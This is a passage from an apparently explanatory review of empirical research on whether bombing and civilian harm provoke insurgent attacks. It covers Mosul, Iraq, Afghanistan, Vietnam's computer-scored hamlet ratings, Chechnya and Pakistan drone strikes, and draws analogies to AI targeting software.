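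In the east, an elite and ethnically mixed counter-terrorism force cleared the streets house by house, and senior US commanders had to approve every coalition airstrike. This restraint contributed to the force losing three-quarters of its fighting strength. In the west, the coalition therefore relied on the federal police, who were mostly Shia in a mostly Sunni city and who used rockets and artillery heavily. New rules let lower-ranking Iraqi commanders call in airstrikes faster, and the coalition raised its civilian casualty cut-off slightly above zero. Commanders also stopped trying to wear Islamic State down and instead aimed to trap and kill all its remaining fighters.

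About eight months after the battle, interviewers surveyed 1,458 residents. Those in the west were 8 percentage points more likely to have lost a member of their household. When asked how likely each Iraqi force was to kill innocent civilians in a future conflict, residents of the west rated the forces as more likely to do so, by 0.17 points on the survey's scale. They were also nearly 12 per cent more likely to choose an answer other than "very unlikely".

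The difference in losses did not explain the difference in opinion. Krick and colleagues removed the estimated effect of harm from people's answers, then compared the two sides of the river. They counted as harm deaths and injuries in the household, damage to the home, and wrecked buildings that satellites had detected nearby. The gap in opinion stayed about the same size. In interviews, residents distinguished harm that the fighting made necessary from unnecessary harm. Several said that much of the destruction in the west was avoidable, because commanders could have let Islamic State's fighters leave for the desert.

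Since the troops, weapons, rules and aims all changed together, the study cannot show which change people minded. Its measure of legitimacy also partly reflects what people expect to happen next. Someone who watched the police fire rockets into a crowded district might reasonably expect them to do it again, without having decided whether the war was just. Even so, the finding is awkward for a military that hopes to protect its reputation by reducing deaths per strike. Krick and colleagues suggest that soldiers earn credit by visibly taking risks to spare civilians, which is harder to do from an aircraft.

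### From opinions to attacks

Neither survey recorded what people did afterwards, and opinions only loosely predict actions. Wright and colleagues found that Afghans gave the government more tips after insurgents harmed civilians. This is consistent with the finding that such harm did not make people like ISAF any better, since a villager may despise ISAF and still report a bomb on the road his children walk to school.

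Researchers can use opinion surveys to find a motive for backlash, but they need records of attacks, tips or recruits to show that people acted on it. In a district of 83,000 people, ten new fighters could plant many bombs, but they would be only about one resident in 8,000, too few for an ordinary survey to detect. Half the district could also turn against the army and do nothing, because they were afraid or because they disliked the insurgents even more.

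### Whether compensation prevents attacks

Armies often try to repair the damage with money or aid. Research on these payments also helps explain why insurgents attack after strikes. If helping the victims reduces later attacks, the treatment of civilians must affect the violence in some way, and insurgents are not simply answering every strike to show their resolve.

The most informative evidence comes from Afghanistan. Lyall (2019), in *Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars*, studied 1,061 incidents that harmed civilians. A US-funded programme delivered aid after about half of them, and which half received it was close to random. Insurgents then attacked international forces less often around the places that received aid than around those that did not. Every place in the comparison had suffered harm, so if aid really was assigned almost at random, the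 difference cannot be due to aid workers choosing safer or less damaged villages.

*Too Late to Apologize?* (Silverman, 2020) examines 4,046 condolence payments that Coalition forces made to civilians in Iraq. These payments were also followed by less insurgent violence, but the evidence is weaker because commanders chose when to pay. An officer who has time to find a bereaved family and pay them is probably working in a district that is already calming down, or runs a careful unit that does other things well. Silverman could compare places with similar records of violence, but could not account for the quality of their officers.

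Christopher Blair's *Restitution or Retribution?* (2020) examines US payments between 2004 and 2008 to Iraqis whom the Coalition had detained, then judged innocent and released. Insurgent violence was lower where more of this money went. The effect was largest in Sunni and mixed areas, and for the kinds of attack that neighbours can most easily report. This suggests that compensation worked partly by keeping residents willing to report attacks, and not only by calming men who might otherwise have sought revenge. It also worked better alongside other reforms aimed at the population, so the payments may explain only part of the lower violence.

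These three studies are strong evidence that the treatment of civilians affects insurgent attacks, but they do not prove that the original harm caused the attacks. Suppose that villages which suffer a harmful strike and receive aid later have 80 attacks, while equally harmed villages without aid have 100. The strike may have added 20 attacks, which the aid then prevented. Or the strike may have added none, and the aid reduced violence that would have occurred anyway, for instance by giving young men an income or putting officials in regular contact with villagers.

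To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to give the same aid to unharmed villages. If attacks fell by 20 there too, the aid would be working as ordinary development spending. If they fell only in the harmed villages, the case that harm provokes attacks would be much stronger. Lyall's comparison lacks such a group because the programme existed to help victims.

Compensation also has a practical limit when an air force strikes more often, because someone must first learn who died, accept responsibility and reach the family. US forces have admitted to only a few of the civilian deaths that Airwars lists in Somalia, and a military does not make condolence payments for deaths it does not acknowledge. Targeting software can increase the number of strikes in a day without adding officers to visit the villages afterwards.

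## The Vietnam War's computer-scored bombing

The studies of Iraq and Afghanistan start with civilian casualties and include little about how soldiers chose their targets. For the Vietnam War, researchers can start with the choice of targets. From 1970, American officers used a computer's security rating of each hamlet in South Vietnam as one guide to where to bomb. The system was a crude predecessor of today's targeting software, but economists have been able to measure the effects of its scores.

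### From 169 questions to one number

The United States was defending South Vietnam's government against the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency backed by North Vietnam. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who had previously run the carmaker Ford, wanted to manage the war with data. In 1967 the American and South Vietnamese governments began the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American district advisers graded each hamlet from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match actual conditions, so a defence consulting firm designed a more objective version. In this version, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and others quarterly.

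Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed how the computer turned the answers into a score:

1. It sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it began by treating five security classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely.
2. It adjusted those probabilities after each answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
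3. It gave class A five points, B four, and so on down to one for E, and calculated the hamlet's expected points.
4. It rounded the result to a whole number.
5. It combined the 19 rounded numbers, two or three at a time, using fixed tables, until one number from 1 to 5 remained.

Suppose the adviser answers no when asked whether armed insurgents entered the hamlet at night. The designers expect that answer from 90 per cent of class A hamlets, and from 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the other four classes. After this answer, the probabilities of the five classes are 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent. The expected score is 3.8, which rounds to 4.

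The percentages in the real system were partly arbitrary. Its designers asked military field officers to estimate them, and the officers disagreed widely. The designers discarded the most extreme replies and averaged the rest. The military classified the results, so the advisers who filled in the questionnaires did not know how their answers would be weighted. Planners received only the final whole-number score for each hamlet, and nobody printed or saved the unrounded scores.

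The United States had built the system to track who controlled the countryside. Air Force planners used the score, along with regional goals, the position of friendly troops and enemy movements, to allocate each week's bombing missions. More than half of air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence. Before 1968 planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before allocating a mission. The military cut this procedure down as the air war grew, and a ready-made score is especially useful to staff who have no time to look further.

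### Two hamlets on either side of a threshold

American forces bombed dangerous places more, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would mislead in the way described earlier. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by using the rounding of the scores.

In a simplified version of the system with only two topics, two hypothetical hamlets, East and West, both score 4.7 on the first. On the second, East scores 4.51 and West 4.49, perhaps because one adviser gave a slightly different answer about a market. East's scores round to 5 and 5, and West's to 5 and 4. The system then combines each pair using a table that gives their average, rounded down, so East gets a 5 (very secure) and West gets a 4. The planner sees different ratings for two hamlets whose underlying scores are almost identical.

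That difference affected where the bombs fell. Hamlets that barely earned an A had about a 5 per cent chance of being hit in a given month, while those that just missed it had about a 10 per cent chance. About 50 of 1,000 hamlets like East would be hit, compared with about 100 of 1,000 like West. The additional 50 would be bombed because of a rounding rule, which is close to chance. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

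Dell and Querubin could do the calculation only because the raw answers survived on computer tapes that lawyers had subpoenaed in a case involving IBM. They found the classified percentages in uncatalogued papers at an army base in Washington, recomputed the unrounded scores, and measured how far each hamlet was from its nearest threshold.

Across all the thresholds, the share of months in which hamlets were hit before the American withdrawal was 4.4 percentage points higher just below a threshold than just above it. The published results imply that hamlets just below a threshold were also about 4.5 points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village. Dividing the second difference by the first gives an increase of about 1.03 points in the chance of a squad for each extra percentage point of months with bombing. Friendly fire hit the average hamlet's surroundings in 26 per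 cent of months, so going from no bombing to the average raises that chance by 1.03 × 26, or about 27 points.

This method works only if the threshold changed nothing except the bombing, and there is good evidence that it didn't. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had previously been similar in bombing, insurgent attacks and nearly everything else on record. In the following quarter, ground troops, naval attacks and aid teams did not differ across the threshold either. The best check comes from 1969, when the computer calculated the scores in a trial but nobody sent them to planners. Falling below a threshold that year had no effect on later bombing.

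### More guerrillas and fewer tax collectors

The table gives the estimated effects of going from no bombing to the average amount, over the period until American forces left.

| Outcome | Sample average | Change with average bombing | Significant at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points | Yes |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 points | Yes |
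| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points | Yes |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians that month | 16% | +9 points | No |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points | Yes |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points | Yes |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points | Yes |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points | No |

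The guerrilla squads matter most because their members were part-time fighters from the village, so more squads meant that more local people had joined, not just that the Viet Cong had moved troops around. Nearby areas did not become safer either. The losses on the government's side matter because the strategic aim was a South Vietnamese state that could survive without American troops. Some strategists had also hoped that bombing would drive villagers into government-controlled cities, but Dell and Querubin found no clear effect on hamlet populations.

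The scoring system made matters worse because bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made more bombing likely. An officer who looked only at the latest figures would have had a reasonable case for every additional raid.

The direction of bombing's effect is much better established than its size. For guerrilla squads, the 95 per cent range for the estimate runs from about 5 to 49 points. The rounding changed bombing by 4.4 points, and the table describes a change six times as large, so its figures depend on the assumption that each additional month of bombing does the same damage.

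The results also apply mainly to marginal targets. If planners had detailed intelligence about an important base, they would have bombed it whatever its score, so such raids do not affect the estimates. About four-fifths of the hamlets in the comparison were near the line between A and B or between B and C, so they were already fairly secure. Dell and Querubin suggest that their findings fit a campaign that speeds up its strikes without expanding its intelligence to match. The findings are much less informative about a well-prepared attack on an insurgent stronghold.

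Most of the outcome data come from the same advisers' questionnaires, and an adviser might have exaggerated enemy activity to justify a raid. But opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers and separate military records showed effects in the same direction. The effects were also similar in the year after the Americans left, when South Vietnamese staff collected the data.

### Who controlled the hamlets in 1969

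An earlier study, *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011), used a different method and covered more of the insurgents' strongholds. It followed about 10,000 hamlets through the second half of 1969, using the hamlet system's rating of Viet Cong military presence as a five-step measure of control. It then compared how control changed from July to December in hamlets with and without aerial bombing within two kilometres in September.

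Among hamlets that the insurgents fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed were still fully controlled in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control, 39 per cent of those bombed became contested or moved to the government's side, compared with 50 per cent of those not bombed. Bombed hamlets did worse from every starting point, although the difference in contested hamlets was small enough to be due to chance.

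American aircraft bombed fully insurgent-controlled hamlets about ten times as often as fully government-controlled ones, so bombed hamlets may have stayed under insurgent control simply because the government was already losing there. But among hamlets matched on earlier control, population, terrain and development, a bombed insurgent stronghold was still 13 percentage points more likely to remain one than an unbombed one.

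Kocher and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the bombing by using insurgent control in July and August to predict September's bombing. This is valid only if control in those months was related to control in December solely through the bombing and the September rating. Dell and Querubin doubt it, and they are probably right, because each rating was an imperfect measure and July's would contain information about a hamlet's loyalties that September's missed. The results also suggest a problem, since one version implies that bombing moved a hamlet 9.2 steps towards the insurgents on a scale where the largest possible move is four.

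The two studies found effects in the same direction using different methods and data from different years, though both depend on reports from the same system. Kocher and colleagues' simpler comparisons are useful because they include strongholds, but they are weaker evidence of causation.

Both studies conflict with Lyall's finding that random Russian shelling reduced attacks from Chechen villages. Kocher and colleagues suggest that attacks are a poor measure of insurgent strength, because insurgents who fully control a village have no need to attack it. They also suggest that Chechen fighters were organised locally, so their neighbours may have been able to press them to stop, while the Viet Cong answered to a party hierarchy outside the village. The first explanation does not fit Dell and Querubin's results very well, since they estimate that attacks rose along with insurgent control, though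 the rise in attacks is less certain. The second explanation is plausible but untested.

### The Army, the Marines and the body count

Dell and Querubin also compared the Marines' way of fighting with the Army's. Until March 1970 the Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the Army commanded the region next to it. The Marines placed small units in villages to work with local militias, and built schools and clinics. The Army relied on large sweeps and heavy "firepower", the word that William Westmoreland, who led American forces in Vietnam, used to sum up the strategy.

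The services also measured success differently. The Marines tracked their own work on village security and development. The Army preferred the body count (the number of enemy dead), days of large operations, ammunition used and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The Air Force counted missions flown and tons of bombs dropped.

American leaders used the body count because they hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the Viet Cong lost people faster than it could recruit them. But the count left out new recruits, which the later counterinsurgency manual warned about. It was also unreliable, because units exaggerated it and included civilians. In a 1970 internal report, the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that pressure for a high body count led troops to break the rules protecting civilians.

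In the bombing data, recorded Viet Cong deaths rose near the hamlets that were bombed more, even as guerrilla squads became more common there. The estimated increase, about 45 deaths where the average was 9, is too imprecise to take literally. Still, a commander who judged those districts by enemy dead would have thought the war there was going well.

Dell and Querubin compared the services using 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the border between the two regions. Hamlets on the Marine side were 56 percentage points less likely to have armed Viet Cong present and 48 points less likely to be attacked, and they had better schooling and health care. The Viet Cong's political organisation did not differ between the two sides, so the Marines may have suppressed the fighters without removing the network behind them. In surveys over a wider area, people in the Marine region were 16 points more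 likely to say they liked Americans.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the rounding thresholds. Thousands of hamlets fell on one side of a threshold or the other almost by chance, but there was only one border, and it followed older provincial boundaries. Other differences between the two sides could therefore explain the results. For example, the Marine side had more roads, and Marine officers could spend a full year in combat posts, while Army officers spent six months. The opinion surveys are weaker evidence still. Only 13 surveyed hamlets were near the border, so that comparison includes hamlets up to 100 kilometres away on each side. The surveys also began in the month when the Army took command of the Marine region.

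Even if the Marines' approach caused the difference, it combined village patrols, aid and lighter use of weapons, so nobody can tell which part helped. The historian Austin Long's study of districts that the Army took over from the Marines in 1967 does offer separate evidence that the services behaved differently in the same place. Refugees left five times faster after the change, and 88 per cent of the Army's artillery rounds were fired without a specific target.

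### How close the analogy with AI is

Like the outputs of modern targeting systems, the hamlet score gave officers a simple rating to act on and no practical way to see how it was calculated. The planner who read a 4 for West could not know that the score had missed a 5 by a hundredth of a point, or that the percentages behind it were averages of officers' conflicting guesses.

However, the bombing failed mainly because planners used the score to decide where bombing would help, when it only estimated where the enemy was strong. Opacity was a lesser problem. The score was a reasonable guide to security, since large changes in it followed real changes on the ground. A hospital would make the same mistake as the planners if it gave a drug to its sickest patients without checking whether the drug worked. A more accurate score would have directed the bombs more reliably to insecure hamlets, but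 the bombs would still have made those hamlets less secure.

Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, tried to build a better score using data from late 1969 and early 1970. They kept the system's structure but adjusted its tables to favour good later outcomes for safety, the economy and civic life. The new tables rated most places as more secure and gave more weight to economic and social conditions and less to military ones. But Jia and colleagues treat late 1969 as the score's first quarter in use, whereas Dell and Querubin describe it as the trial, when planners did not have the scores. If Dell and Querubin are right, a different score could not have changed the bombing in those months, and the new tables would show only that certain ratings were correlated with good outcomes, not that they would have caused them.

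Bombing in Vietnam was much less accurate than it is with present systems. Half of the bombs from an F-105, a common American bomber, landed more than 447 feet (136 metres) from the target. A circle of that radius covers nearly six hectares, enough to include a whole hamlet. Guided bombs now usually land within a few metres of where the crew aims them. The United States also dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, including napalm and cluster bombs. Some effects of that campaign might not appear at all in a war with a few hundred precise strikes.

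The most important difference may be that the hamlet score rated places, while a system such as Lavender reportedly rates people. Kocher and colleagues explain why this could matter. If people who help the insurgents face a 10 per cent risk of being killed and everyone else faces 1 per cent, villagers can protect themselves by staying out of the war. But if bombing the whole hamlet exposes everyone to a 5 per cent risk, staying out offers no protection, and joining the insurgents may even be safer. On this reasoning, accurate strikes on individuals should provoke less backlash than the bombing of Vietnam did.

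That advantage shrinks if the list includes many civilians or the army bombs suspects at home, because the risk then falls again on people who stayed out of the fighting. The results from Vietnam are therefore a fair warning about fast strikes on weak intelligence, but a poor basis for predicting the effects of a carefully checked strike on one commander.

### Bombing without a count of the dead

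These studies provide strong evidence that bombing populated areas of South Vietnam strengthened the insurgents, but they do not establish that civilian deaths were the reason. The bombing measure in Dell and Querubin's main results records only whether air or artillery fire hit in or near a populated part of the village that month, so it does not distinguish a raid that killed forty people from one that burned an empty field next to the houses.

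Anger over the dead is a natural explanation, and Dell and Querubin, drawing on memoirs and interviews, favour grievances. When the research organisation RAND interviewed 2,400 Viet Cong defectors and prisoners, volunteers reported more grievances against the government than forced recruits did. But the volunteers also reported more economic hardship, and their grievances included false accusations and crimes by government troops. Newswise's *Aerial Bombing Can Swell the Ranks of Insurgents*, a press release about Kocher and colleagues' study, states that bombing drove neutral civilians to the enemy side. However, the study measured who controlled the hamlets and did not record whether or why anyone changed sides.

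Even raids that killed no one could have helped the Viet Cong in several other ways. Bombing reduced the supply of manufactured goods, so a farmer might have joined because he had less to lose, although the economic effects were weaker and slower than the military ones. Children lost access to schools, and a senior Viet Cong leader later wrote that school closures in 1971 had helped recruitment. Officials afraid of the next raid may have stopped visiting, leaving the insurgents as the only authority.

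## Evidence against the civilian-harm explanation

Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, but the records from Vietnam do not show whether it did so by killing civilians. Newer records from Iraq and Afghanistan let researchers separate, at least roughly, the effect of civilian harm from the effect of the strikes themselves. They suggest that insurgents retaliate for airstrikes whether or not the strikes hurt civilians. Some studies of Chechnya and Pakistan found fewer attacks after the use of force, which is a different problem for the theory of backlash.

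### Heavier bombing in Iraq

*Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Arbitrary Spillover and Carryover Effects* (Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 days of the Iraq War, from February 2007 to July 2008. Declassified records give the dates of US airstrikes and insurgent attacks, and their locations, typically to within ten metres. Earlier researchers usually added up such records by district or province, which loses information. A bomb dropped near a district's edge may provoke an ambush two kilometres away in the next district. In a comparison of districts, the bombed one would then look calm and its neighbour would look violent for no apparent reason.

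Mukaigawara and colleagues instead treated each day as a map of the whole country. They asked how many attacks would have occurred in Iraq if American aircraft had followed a different schedule, such as six strikes a day instead of one, with the same geographical spread as in 2006. This approach allowed a strike to have effects anywhere in the country, including days later.

Nobody ran that experiment, so they estimated its result by giving more weight to days that resembled it:

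1. They modelled where and how often strikes normally fell, given population, aid, roads, rivers, cities, and the strikes and insurgent attacks of the previous day, week and month.
2. For each day, they calculated how likely the actual strikes were under this model, and how likely they would have been under the imagined schedule.
3. They divided the probability under the imagined schedule by the probability under the model, which gave the day's weight.
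4. For a schedule lasting several days, they multiplied the daily weights together and used the result to average the attacks that followed.

If a day's strikes were 1.5 times as likely under the imagined schedule, that day gets a weight of 1.5. Fourteen such days in a row get a combined weight of 1.5¹⁴, or about 290. The researchers rescaled the weights to make the estimates more stable, but a few unusual fortnights can still dominate the result, because 499 days contain only 35 separate fortnights.

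Raising the rate from one strike a day to between two and six, for one to two weeks, led to an estimated 7.5 to 26 additional small-arms attacks a day across Iraq. The effect was largest under the heaviest bombing, at six strikes a day, with about five more attacks for each extra strike. For comparison, Iraq averaged about 92 insurgent attacks of all kinds a day in the five years that Condra and Shapiro studied. Roadside bombings also increased, but only after about two weeks of at least three strikes a day.

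Mukaigawara and colleagues report that the rise became statistically significant after 7 to 10 days, and they take this as the time insurgents needed to plan. (Their detailed results give 9 to 14 days for gunfire.) These are days of continuous heavier bombing, not days since a single strike, so the delay has another possible explanation. Each strike might raise attacks slightly from the next day onwards, and the combined effect of many strikes might become detectable only in the second week.

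### Testing civilian harm as the link

To find out whether civilian harm caused the rise, the researchers kept the number of strikes at six a day, about four of them in Baghdad. They then changed only the odds that a strike would hit a civilian site. If *p* is the original probability, multiplying the odds by δ gives a new probability of

δ*p* / (δ*p* + 1 − *p*)

The values used for δ were 1.5, 2 and 2.5. If 15 per cent of strikes initially hit civilian sites, a δ of 2.5 raises that share to about 31 per cent. At four strikes a day in Baghdad, that is about 0.6 more strikes a day on civilian sites.

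Mukaigawara and colleagues found no significant change in attacks around Baghdad or in Iraq as a whole. The result was the same in Sunni, Shia and mixed areas. This contradicts the view that harm to civilians is the main reason airstrikes provoke attacks.

The test is strong enough to reject that view if the measure of harm is sound. If each strike led to five attacks on average, and all of those attacks came from the 15 per cent of strikes that hit civilian sites, each strike on a civilian site would cause about 33 attacks. An extra 0.6 such strikes a day would then add about 20 attacks a day. The estimates, including their margins of error, are within about one attack a day of zero, so an effect of 20 would be obvious.

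But the test can't rule out an effect as small as the one found in earlier research on Iraq. Condra and Shapiro used matching and estimated nearly one extra attack in the week after a typical incident. At that rate, 0.6 more harmful strikes a day would add about 0.6 attacks a day, which is within the margin of error. Civilian deaths could therefore cause some attacks in Iraq even if airstrikes cause many more in other ways.

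The article is also unclear about which way the researchers changed the odds. They write that they increased civilian harm, but they describe the chance of hitting civilians as falling and the chance of hitting military targets as rising. This inconsistency matters less because they found no effect. If harm strongly affected attacks, a change in either direction should have shown it.

### Buildings counted as harm

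The weakest part of the study is its measure of civilian harm. Coders looked at satellite images of each strike site, drew a circle for the bomb's blast radius (39 metres for one type of 2,000-pound bomb) and recorded what lay inside it. Two people classified each site and agreed 95 per cent of the time. The researchers counted homes and settlements as civilian, and roads and empty land as military.

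That procedure records what kind of place a bomb hit, but not whether anyone was there. A house may have been empty, or insurgents may have been using it as a base. A minibus on a main road would count as a military target even with a family inside.

Such errors make a real effect look smaller. Suppose 30 of 100 strikes on homes and 10 of 100 strikes on roads and empty land hurt a civilian, and each harmful strike provokes five attacks. Strikes on homes would then lead to 150 attacks, and strikes elsewhere to 50. A researcher relying on the images would therefore estimate that harming civilians provokes one extra attack per strike, when it actually provokes five.

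Mukaigawara and colleagues chose the images because casualty reports miss so much. Press reports and Iraq Body Count's records link only 112 of 3,159 strikes (3.5 per cent) to civilian casualties, while more than 15 per cent of targets were civilian structures. Destroying a family's home is also serious harm, even if nobody dies.

The researchers repeated the test with reported casualties and again found no consistent effect, although some estimates for three-day periods were positive. This test has little statistical power because, according to the appendix, only 1.5 per cent of strikes in the main period had reported casualties, which would be fewer than 50 strikes. The agreement between two such different measures is somewhat reassuring, but errors in both tend to hide an effect of civilian harm, so it is weaker evidence than if the errors biased the results in opposite directions.

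### The resolve theory

As an alternative to anger over civilian harm, Mukaigawara and colleagues propose that insurgents strike back to protect their reputation for resolve, meaning their willingness and ability to keep fighting. Suppose an airstrike kills several fighters outside a town. Residents who had kept quiet out of fear may decide that the group is finished and start talking to the army. An ambush the following week would show them that the group is still fighting. The insurgents would have this motive even if the airstrike had killed no civilians.

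On this theory, civilians still matter, but as an audience whose loyalty the insurgents are afraid of losing. The researchers contrast its predictions with those of theories based on grievance:

| | Revenge or information from angry civilians | Resolve | Result in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where insurgents retaliate | Near the bombed site | Wherever they can reach troops | About 70 per cent of the rise in gunfire was within 10 km of a major road |
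| When | At once, or months or years later | Soon, before their reputation suffers | After one to two weeks of heavier bombing |
| Whom they attack | Whoever is nearby | Well-protected troops | More gunfire near US bases, and more roadside bombs where units had many armoured vehicles |
| Whether civilian harm matters | Yes | No | No detectable effect |

Another hypothetical scenario kept five strikes a day but moved more of them to small and medium-sized cities without a US base. The estimated effect on attacks was slightly negative. If anger at bombs falling near homes were the main cause, attacks should probably have risen, although these cities also had fewer American troops to attack.

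Most of these results fit a revenge theory nearly as well. A man who wants to avenge his brother's death must go where the Americans are, which in Iraq meant roads and bases. Insurgent attacks were already concentrated along roads, so we would expect additional attacks to be there too. Only the finding that civilian harm had no effect clearly favours resolve over revenge, and that finding depends on the satellite measure.

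Ground operations are a more serious problem. When an army begins an offensive, it sends more patrols into insurgent areas, where insurgents shoot at them, and calls in more aircraft to support them. Airstrikes and insurgent attacks would then rise together, mostly near roads and bases, even if neither the airstrikes nor the insurgents' concern for their reputation caused the attacks. Whether the strikes harmed civilians would make little difference to the number of attacks. The researchers controlled for recent violence and the 2007 surge of American troops, but they had no daily records of patrols. Offensives could therefore account for part of the effect they attribute to bombing.

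Nobody has directly observed the motive. Captured orders or intercepted messages could show whether commanders ordered attacks to look strong, and would be better evidence than the location of the attacks.

### Mock bombing runs in Afghanistan

Jason Lyall, who co-wrote the Iraqi study, had earlier developed the resolve theory in *Bombing to Lose?*, an unpublished paper about Afghanistan. He used US Air Force records of nearly 23,000 airstrikes and "shows of force" between 2006 and 2011. In a show of force, a jet flies low over a place as if to bomb it but releases no weapon. Lyall matched places that aircraft had bombed or threatened in this way with similar places that they had not, and compared the insurgent attacks that followed.

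Attacks rose after airstrikes and stayed higher for at least 90 days. Civilian casualties explained little of the increase. The most direct challenge to the civilian-harm explanation is that attacks also rose after shows of force (mock bombing runs). These kill nobody and destroy nothing, so deaths and property damage cannot explain that increase.

However, commanders often request these flights because troops on the ground are in danger or expect to be. If an officer hears on the radio that fighters are gathering near a village and asks for a jet, attacks may rise there whether or not the jet arrives. Lyall could match places on their recorded history of violence, but not on what the officer had just heard. A low-flying jet may also frighten and anger people who remember earlier bombs, so attacks after a harmless flight could still be partly a response to past harm.

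The source of the harm may help explain why this result differs from the evidence for revenge in Afghanistan. Few of the casualties that Condra and colleagues studied came from airstrikes, and Afghans may have reacted differently to a shooting at a checkpoint, where they could see who fired and judge whether the soldier had any reason to. The time period does not explain the difference, because Condra and colleagues found the largest effect of civilian casualties after 14 weeks (98 days), close to the end of Lyall's 90-day period.

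Lyall's findings on aid also count against a pure resolve theory. Insurgents attacked less where civilians received help after a harmful incident. If insurgents cared only about their military reputation, aid to victims should not have changed how often they attacked. The simplest way to reconcile the two findings is that insurgents have a reason to respond to any strike, but an army's treatment of civilians affects how many fighters and how much help the insurgents have to respond with.

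### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Lyall also produced the best-known evidence that indiscriminate force can reduce attacks. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) examines 159 Russian artillery strikes on Chechen villages and towns between 2000 and 2005. The shelling killed at least 265 people, wounded 368 and damaged or destroyed at least 583 buildings.

The design depends on the shelling being haphazard. About 71 per cent of it came from a base at Shali, whose gunners followed a doctrine of firing at random intervals on random days, without evidence of enemy movement. The rest came from the Khankala base, where Lyall attributes most of the firing to drunkenness and accidents. Villagers petitioned the Russian authorities to stop it, and prosecutors charged some of the soldiers.

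Because the gunners might still have known which villages were dangerous, Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled over the same period, matching them on population, poverty, altitude, nearby garrisons, recent insurgent attacks, recent Russian sweeps and other factors. In the shelled villages, average attacks fell from 2.11 in the 90 days before the shelling to 1.50 in the 90 days after, while in the paired villages they fell from 2.15 to 2.05. Shelling therefore reduced attacks by an estimated 0.51 per village, or 24 per cent. Over all 159 strikes, that is about 81 fewer attacks, with a 95 per cent range of 28 to 136.

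Civilian deaths did not provoke more attacks either. Strikes that killed or wounded someone were followed by fewer attacks than strikes that harmed no one, although the number of victims made no clear difference. Lyall suggests that villagers blamed the rebels for drawing fire on the village and pressed them to stop. Chechen rebels fought in small groups organised by village and relied on their neighbours, so they could not easily ignore this pressure.

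Attacks can fall without the insurgency weakening, as Kocher and colleagues argued in comparing Chechnya with Vietnam. Families may have fled the shelled villages, leaving fewer people there to carry out attacks. Russian patrols may have stayed away from places their own artillery was hitting, so insurgents had fewer targets.

The main objection, from later research based on ethnographic accounts from Chechen villages, is that less violence in a shelled village over a few months does not show that shelling worked, because reprisals may come later or somewhere else. A young man who loses his father may wait a year, then join a group in another district to keep soldiers away from his mother's house. Lyall argues that movement between villages was limited because rebels rarely mounted joint raids and could not predict which village would be shelled next. That makes a large shift of violence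 to neighbouring villages less likely, but it does not address revenge after the 90 days.

The result is still an important exception to the usual theory. But an army could not lawfully act on it, because firing at random into populated villages violates the laws of war even if it reduces attacks. It is also weak evidence about targeting software, which officers would use to choose a particular house rather than to shell a valley at random.

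### Drone strikes in Pakistan

American drone strikes in north-west Pakistan are closer to the kind of killing that AI targeting software supports. The United States used them against al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network, an Afghan insurgent group. American intelligence officers spent days or weeks following particular people, and no large American force was nearby for the militants to attack.

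*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) reported that militant violence fell in the weeks when drones struck. It compared the seven districts of the tribal areas week by week from 2007 to 2011. Strikes were associated with fewer terrorist attacks, fewer deaths from them and fewer killings of tribal elders, whom militants often accused of helping the enemy. The militants did not seem to have moved their attacks to neighboring areas, since violence also fell slightly there.

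Johnston and Sarbahi think strikes disrupt and weaken militant groups. A bomb-maker who fears drones may avoid meetings, stop using the telephone and move house often, all of which slows the next attack. But they found no evidence that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike. They also had no data on recruitment, so they couldn't test the critics' main argument, that anger over drones brings militants new members. A study of changes over a few weeks could easily detect the disruption without detecting an increase in recruitment.

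The other problem is that the United States chose when to strike, and it may have had its best intelligence when militants were already divided or in hiding. Attacks might have fallen in those weeks anyway. Other researchers who looked at short periods found instead that Taliban and al-Qaeda attacks in Pakistan rose in the first week after a strike and fell in the second. They found no significant effect on attacks across the border in Afghanistan. Since such similar data gave opposite results for the same week, the choice of statistical model probably matters a great deal.

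Natural experiments have since given more support to the critics. Economists used daily wind conditions, which affect whether drones can operate, to estimate the effect of strikes, and found that they increased terrorism in the following days and weeks. This method avoids much of the timing problem, provided that wind affects terrorist attacks only through the drones and does not, for example, also keep militants at home.

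Anouk Rigterink used a different source of chance, which was whether a drone strike aimed at a terrorist leader killed or missed the leader. Political Science Now summarises the study in *drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*. The groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The difference was significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 48 to 70 per cent.

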